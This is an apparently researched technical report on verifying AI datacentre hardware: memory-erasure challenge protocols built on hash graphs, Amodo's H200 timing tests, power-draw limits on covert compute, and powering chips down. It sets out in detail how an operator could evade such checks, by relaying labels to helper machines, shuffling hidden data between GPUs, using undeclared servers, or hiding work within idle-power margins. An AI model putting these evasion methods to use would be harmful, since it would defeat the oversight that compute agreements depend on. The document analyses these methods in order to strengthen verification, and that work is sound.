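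Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, trace the method to Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik. In their 2010 protocol, the verifier sends as much random data as the memory can hold, and the device returns a code computed from all of it. The last bits sent are the key for that code, so the device can't start computing early and discard data as it arrives. A year later, Stefan Dziembowski and colleagues replaced the long transmission with a short seed, but the computation needed to expand the seed grew with the square of the memory size. A faster method from 2014 could prove erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

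Most of these protocols assumed that the device could not communicate with anyone else during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that any outside helper is too far away to help between a challenge and its answer. The helper may have unlimited memory and computing power, and may communicate with the device between challenges. The verifier therefore sends many short challenges, each with a strict time limit, and the device should only need to look up each answer.

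If the device keeps only a fraction f of the required data, it can answer a random question with probability of about f. The chance of passing r questions is at most about

f^r

Bursuc and colleagues give the example of a device with 100 kilobytes of memory, 6 of which contain malware. The device has about a 94% chance of answering each question correctly, so its chance of passing all 112 questions is 1 in 1,000. To have a 95% chance of detecting 1 hidden gigabyte among the 141 on an H200, a verifier would need about 420 questions.

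Gil-Pons and colleagues were the first to directly compare such protocols on real hardware. They ran seven of them on three microcontrollers, the largest with 440 kilobytes of memory, and slow devices took several seconds. No protocol was best in every setting. An AI server with eight H200s has more than two million times as much memory on its GPUs alone, so the time needed to fill it is a serious problem.

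### A graph of hashes

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* applies the protocol by Bursuc and colleagues to AI servers. Amodo wants to combine wipes with network taps and recomputation so that an operator can't keep undeclared data on a machine from one job to the next.

Amodo chose to send a short seed and have each machine generate its own random data. It had considered sending the data itself over the network, but a rack of servers can hold about 500 terabytes, counting disks, which would take two to three hours to send over a 400-gigabit link.

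The machine builds a graph, a set of numbered points with one-way links between them. Each point n has a label:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

H is a hash function, p₁ to pₖ are the points with links leading into n, and ‖ means joining the data end to end. If point 3 has links from points 1 and 2, the machine has to compute L(1) and L(2) before L(3). The machine fills its memory with labels, and the verifier asks for some of them at random.

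An operator could save space by deleting labels that are easy to recompute. In this small example, an operator who keeps L(1) and L(2) can restore L(3) with a single hash. Bursuc and colleagues therefore designed graphs in which deleting labels always leaves some that are slow to recompute. Suppose the machine must store 65,536 labels from such a graph, but the operator keeps only 60,000 labels, whether required or not. At least 5,536 of the required labels would then each take a chain of at least 65,536 hashes to recompute. Adding processors would not speed up the chain, because each hash needs the result of the one before.

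The test is secure against recomputation if

q < γ

Here q is the number of hashes an operator can compute before the time limit, and γ is the smallest number needed to recompute a missing label.

These graphs require far more hashing than filling the memory alone would. The machine computes many intermediate labels, then overwrites them because they are too easy to recompute. For 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes), it would store 4.4 billion labels but compute 9.1 trillion, more than 2,000 times as many. Amodo's original post gave the wrong times because it left out part of the requirement to store only labels that are hard to recompute. The figures here are from a published correction.

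### The H200 tests

Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. It erased the attached disk and more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory. It then measured hashing speeds on a server with H200 GPUs and a 32-core AMD processor.

A hash function based on AES encryption ran at 40.9 million hashes per second on the processor. Filling 130 gibibytes with one large graph would take 61 hours at that speed, so Amodo divided the memory into small chunks, each with its own graph, and filled them in parallel on 32 processor threads. A chunk of 65,536 32-byte labels occupies 2 mebibytes.

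Amodo sized these graphs for a time limit of 1 millisecond, in which the processor can compute 40,900 hashes. The graph's design requires γ to be a power of two, so Amodo chose the next one up, 65,536. It used a different hash function, BLAKE3, and a γ of 32,768 for the GPU's memory. BLAKE3 runs well on GPUs and comparatively slowly on ordinary processors, while the AES-based function suits the processor. Using different functions makes it harder for either device to recompute the other's labels in time.

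Amodo scaled its results to Nvidia's newer GB200 system, whose servers slide into a rack as trays:

| What the machine fills | Basis of the figure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 130 gibibytes, as one graph | Calculated from hashing speed | 61 hours |
| All memory in a GB200 tray, without disks | Scaled from tests on H200 hardware | 43 minutes |
| One 1-terabyte disk | Measured | About 1 hour 35 minutes |
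| A GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disks | Scaled from the disk test | Possibly more than 24 hours |

Disks are slow because they can't sustain their advertised speed. Amodo's solid-state drive was advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed sharply after writing about 12 gibibytes and averaged only 160 mebibytes per second. Amodo plans to investigate whether writing to several drives at once could shorten the process.

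The 43-minute figure is useful only if someone removes or disconnects the disks. Otherwise, the operator could save a half-trained model to disk before the wipe and reload it afterward. It could also keep the labels on disk and use the memory for hidden work. Cankaya cites a fast solid-state drive that responds in less than 6 microseconds on average, and the time limit is more than 150 times that. Amodo is considering data centers that keep storage separate from the compute trays.

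Some memory also has to hold the operating system, the GPU drivers and the wiping program. Amodo expects to reduce this to less than 1 gibibyte. That is too little for a large model, but enough for about half a billion 16-bit weights or a set of small changes to an approved model.

The tests are good evidence that a machine can generate the fill in a practical time, but not yet that the verifier would catch a cheating operator. Amodo assumed the 1-millisecond limit instead of measuring real response times, and it reported no trials in which anyone tried to cheat. It also had not yet published calculations of how long the challenges would take.

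### How much margin the time limit leaves

The margin against recomputation is small. The graph requires 65,536 hashes, 1.6 times as many as Amodo's processor can compute in a millisecond. An operator whose processor or custom chip computed a chain of hashes more than 1.6 times as fast could delete labels and recompute them in time.

A mathematical shortcut would have the same effect. The proof by Bursuc and colleagues assumes an ideal hash function, whose output nobody can predict without doing the full calculation. Amodo's AES-based function is not a cryptographic hash, though Amodo considers it adequate for this purpose.

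The verifier can increase this margin with relatively little extra hashing. According to Amodo Design, the hashing needed per stored label grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the graph's size. Doubling γ to 131,072 would double the margin but require only about 13% more hashing. Raising it to about a million would keep the test secure against a hasher 25 times as fast as Amodo's, but would require about 56% more hashing. If hashing takes up most of the time, the 43-minute wipe would then take about 67 minutes. Larger graphs also need more temporary working memory, which the machine can't erase as easily.

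A larger graph doesn't help if another machine has a copy of the labels. Amodo describes 1 millisecond as a safe overestimate of the response time. It is safe for recomputation, because a real limit would probably be shorter and leave less time for hashing, but a longer limit also gives an operator more time to read from another machine. An operator could read data from a neighboring server hundreds of times within 1 millisecond.

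The helper wouldn't need a GPU, because answering a challenge only requires looking up a label. An ordinary server with enough memory or fast disks could do it. The fills of all 400 idle GPUs in the earlier example, at 80 gigabytes each, would total 32 terabytes. The December 2025 test is harder to outsource in this respect, because a helper has to process the entire fill for each answer and would need memory about as fast as the GPU's.

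A shorter limit would address both problems. In 1 microsecond, Amodo's processor could compute only about 41 hashes, so a γ of 64 would be enough. By the same rule of thumb, the machine would need only about a seventh as much hashing. But a limit this short would require the timer that Cankaya proposed placing at the server's network connection, and that timer is still untested.

Cankaya's alternative is to physically disconnect the machine from possible helpers. The 1-millisecond limit would then be short enough, because the operator could not fetch labels and would have to recompute them. The verifier would rely on inspecting the cables instead of on a precise clock.

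### Filling every machine at once

If the verifier wiped the machines one at a time, the operator could preserve hidden data by moving it between them. Before the first GPU was wiped, the operator would move its data to spare space elsewhere. Once the verifier released that GPU, the operator could move the second GPU's data there, and so on. An operator with 1,000 GPUs would need only one GPU's worth of free memory to keep almost everything. Amodo points out that the same trick works between disks and between trays.

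The verifier therefore has to fill all the memory before asking any questions. Each machine needs a different seed, or the operator could use one copy of the labels to answer for all of them. The questions also have to be unpredictable, so that the operator can't keep just the labels it expects to need.

Filling every machine at once largely solves the problem of spare GPUs answering for busy ones. If all 1,000 GPUs in the earlier example are full, a GPU that answers for its neighbor would have to store the neighbor's labels as well as its own, and it has no room for them, so the operator gains nothing by relaying challenges within the group. The verifier doesn't need to know which GPU answered, as long as the group's total capacity is correct and no help comes from outside.

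That total has to include every place that can store data, including host memory, disks and caches. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it. An operator could also install more memory than it declares. A timed challenge can show that a machine holds at least a certain amount of data, but not that it has no room for more, so an inspector might have to open some servers to check.

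The calculation fails completely if the operator has undeclared machines. A storage server in the next building could hold the labels for the whole group while the declared GPUs trained a model. Disconnecting the group during the test would prevent this. But no test of the declared machines can detect hidden work that runs entirely on undeclared ones.

Wiping all machines at once also interrupts all permitted work. A 43-minute wipe every day would take 3% of the GPUs' time, not counting the challenges and reloading approved models. A wipe that included the disks could take the entire day.

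Even a perfect wipe shows only that the memory is full of labels at the time of the challenges. On the 400 idle GPUs, the verifier could leave the labels in place and keep asking for them at random times. On the 600 that run an approved model, the model has to replace the labels, and hidden work could start again. The wipe would still erase a half-trained model, which the operator would have to reload from elsewhere. A tap or bandwidth limit on the connection would make that difficult to do quickly without the verifier noticing.

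### Measuring power

A GPU uses much more power when training a model than when idle, so even a simple meter would expose a large hidden training run. Smaller amounts of hidden work are harder to detect.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculated how much work an operator could hide from a power meter. It found that an idle A100 drew between 62.9 watts when cold and 96.2 watts just after a heavy job. Allowing for a 5% measurement error in each direction widened this range to 41.2 watts. An operator could keep the GPU in its lowest-power state and use the difference for hidden work, and the total power draw would still look like that of an idle GPU.

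The cheapest operation they measured, 8-bit multiplication with zeros, cost at least 0.51 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Their method therefore gives an upper limit for a GPU declared idle:

41.2 W ÷ 0.51 pJ ≈ 8.1 × 10¹³ operations per second

This is about 26% of the A100's peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic. The amount of useful hidden work would probably be much lower, because multiplying zeros does not train a model and realistic data can nearly double the energy per operation. The verifier could also narrow the range by requiring the GPU to cool down first.

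Busy GPUs could hide much more work. The limit on hidden work rises to 116% in the worst case, when declared work takes up 42% of the GPU's capacity. It can exceed 100% because hidden work in an 8-bit format runs twice as fast as the declared 16-bit work. Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that would hide at least 41%. Under the strictest conditions they considered, which included rerunning the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%. They measured energy with the GPU's own counter, which they trusted in the laboratory, but a real verifier would need its own meter.

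Kimpson separately tested a sensor that relies on the pattern of the electrical current instead of the total energy. It raised an alarm almost continuously while the GPU did undeclared work unrelated to AI, which is useful if the GPU is supposed to be idle.

However, the detector was difficult to calibrate for idle periods. It flagged 9% of one idle recording but 0.1% of others from the day before. When Kimpson used idle recordings to set the alarm threshold but left them out of the data used to train the detector on normal work, the detector missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no false alarms. A verifier could detect that failure by running a known training job as a test. In such a test, the working detector flagged all of the training, and the faulty one flagged 0.17%.

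A power check doesn't combine well with the December 2025 protocol, because a GPU that reads its whole memory many times a second draws more than idle power. It would combine better with Amodo's method, because occasional lookups should use little energy. The labels would then keep large models out of the memory, and the power meter would limit how much arithmetic the GPU could do in the remaining space.

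### Switching chips off

Cutting a chip's power is the most reliable way to keep it idle. The meter should then read zero, so the operator can't hide work within the normal range of idle power. If idle H100s draw about as much as the A100s that Kimpson and colleagues measured, switching off 400 of them would also save 25 to 38 kilowatts.

The verifier must still ensure that the power stays off, for example by sealing the supply or keeping its own meter on it. Inspectors have to check for a second power cable and count the chips, since an operator could move some to another building. These tasks require site access, but so do disconnecting cables and checking how much memory a server contains. A memory test without site visits carries the risk of help from other machines.

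Filling memory is more useful for chips that have to keep working. Before a group of GPUs switches from one permitted job to another, a wipe can remove anything left over from the first. Cutting the power also clears most of a server's memory, but some data can survive there briefly, and the disks are not erased.

The December 2025 note suggests a much simpler arrangement for GPUs that run an approved model. The United States and China could put them in a shared data center in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would set up each GPU together.
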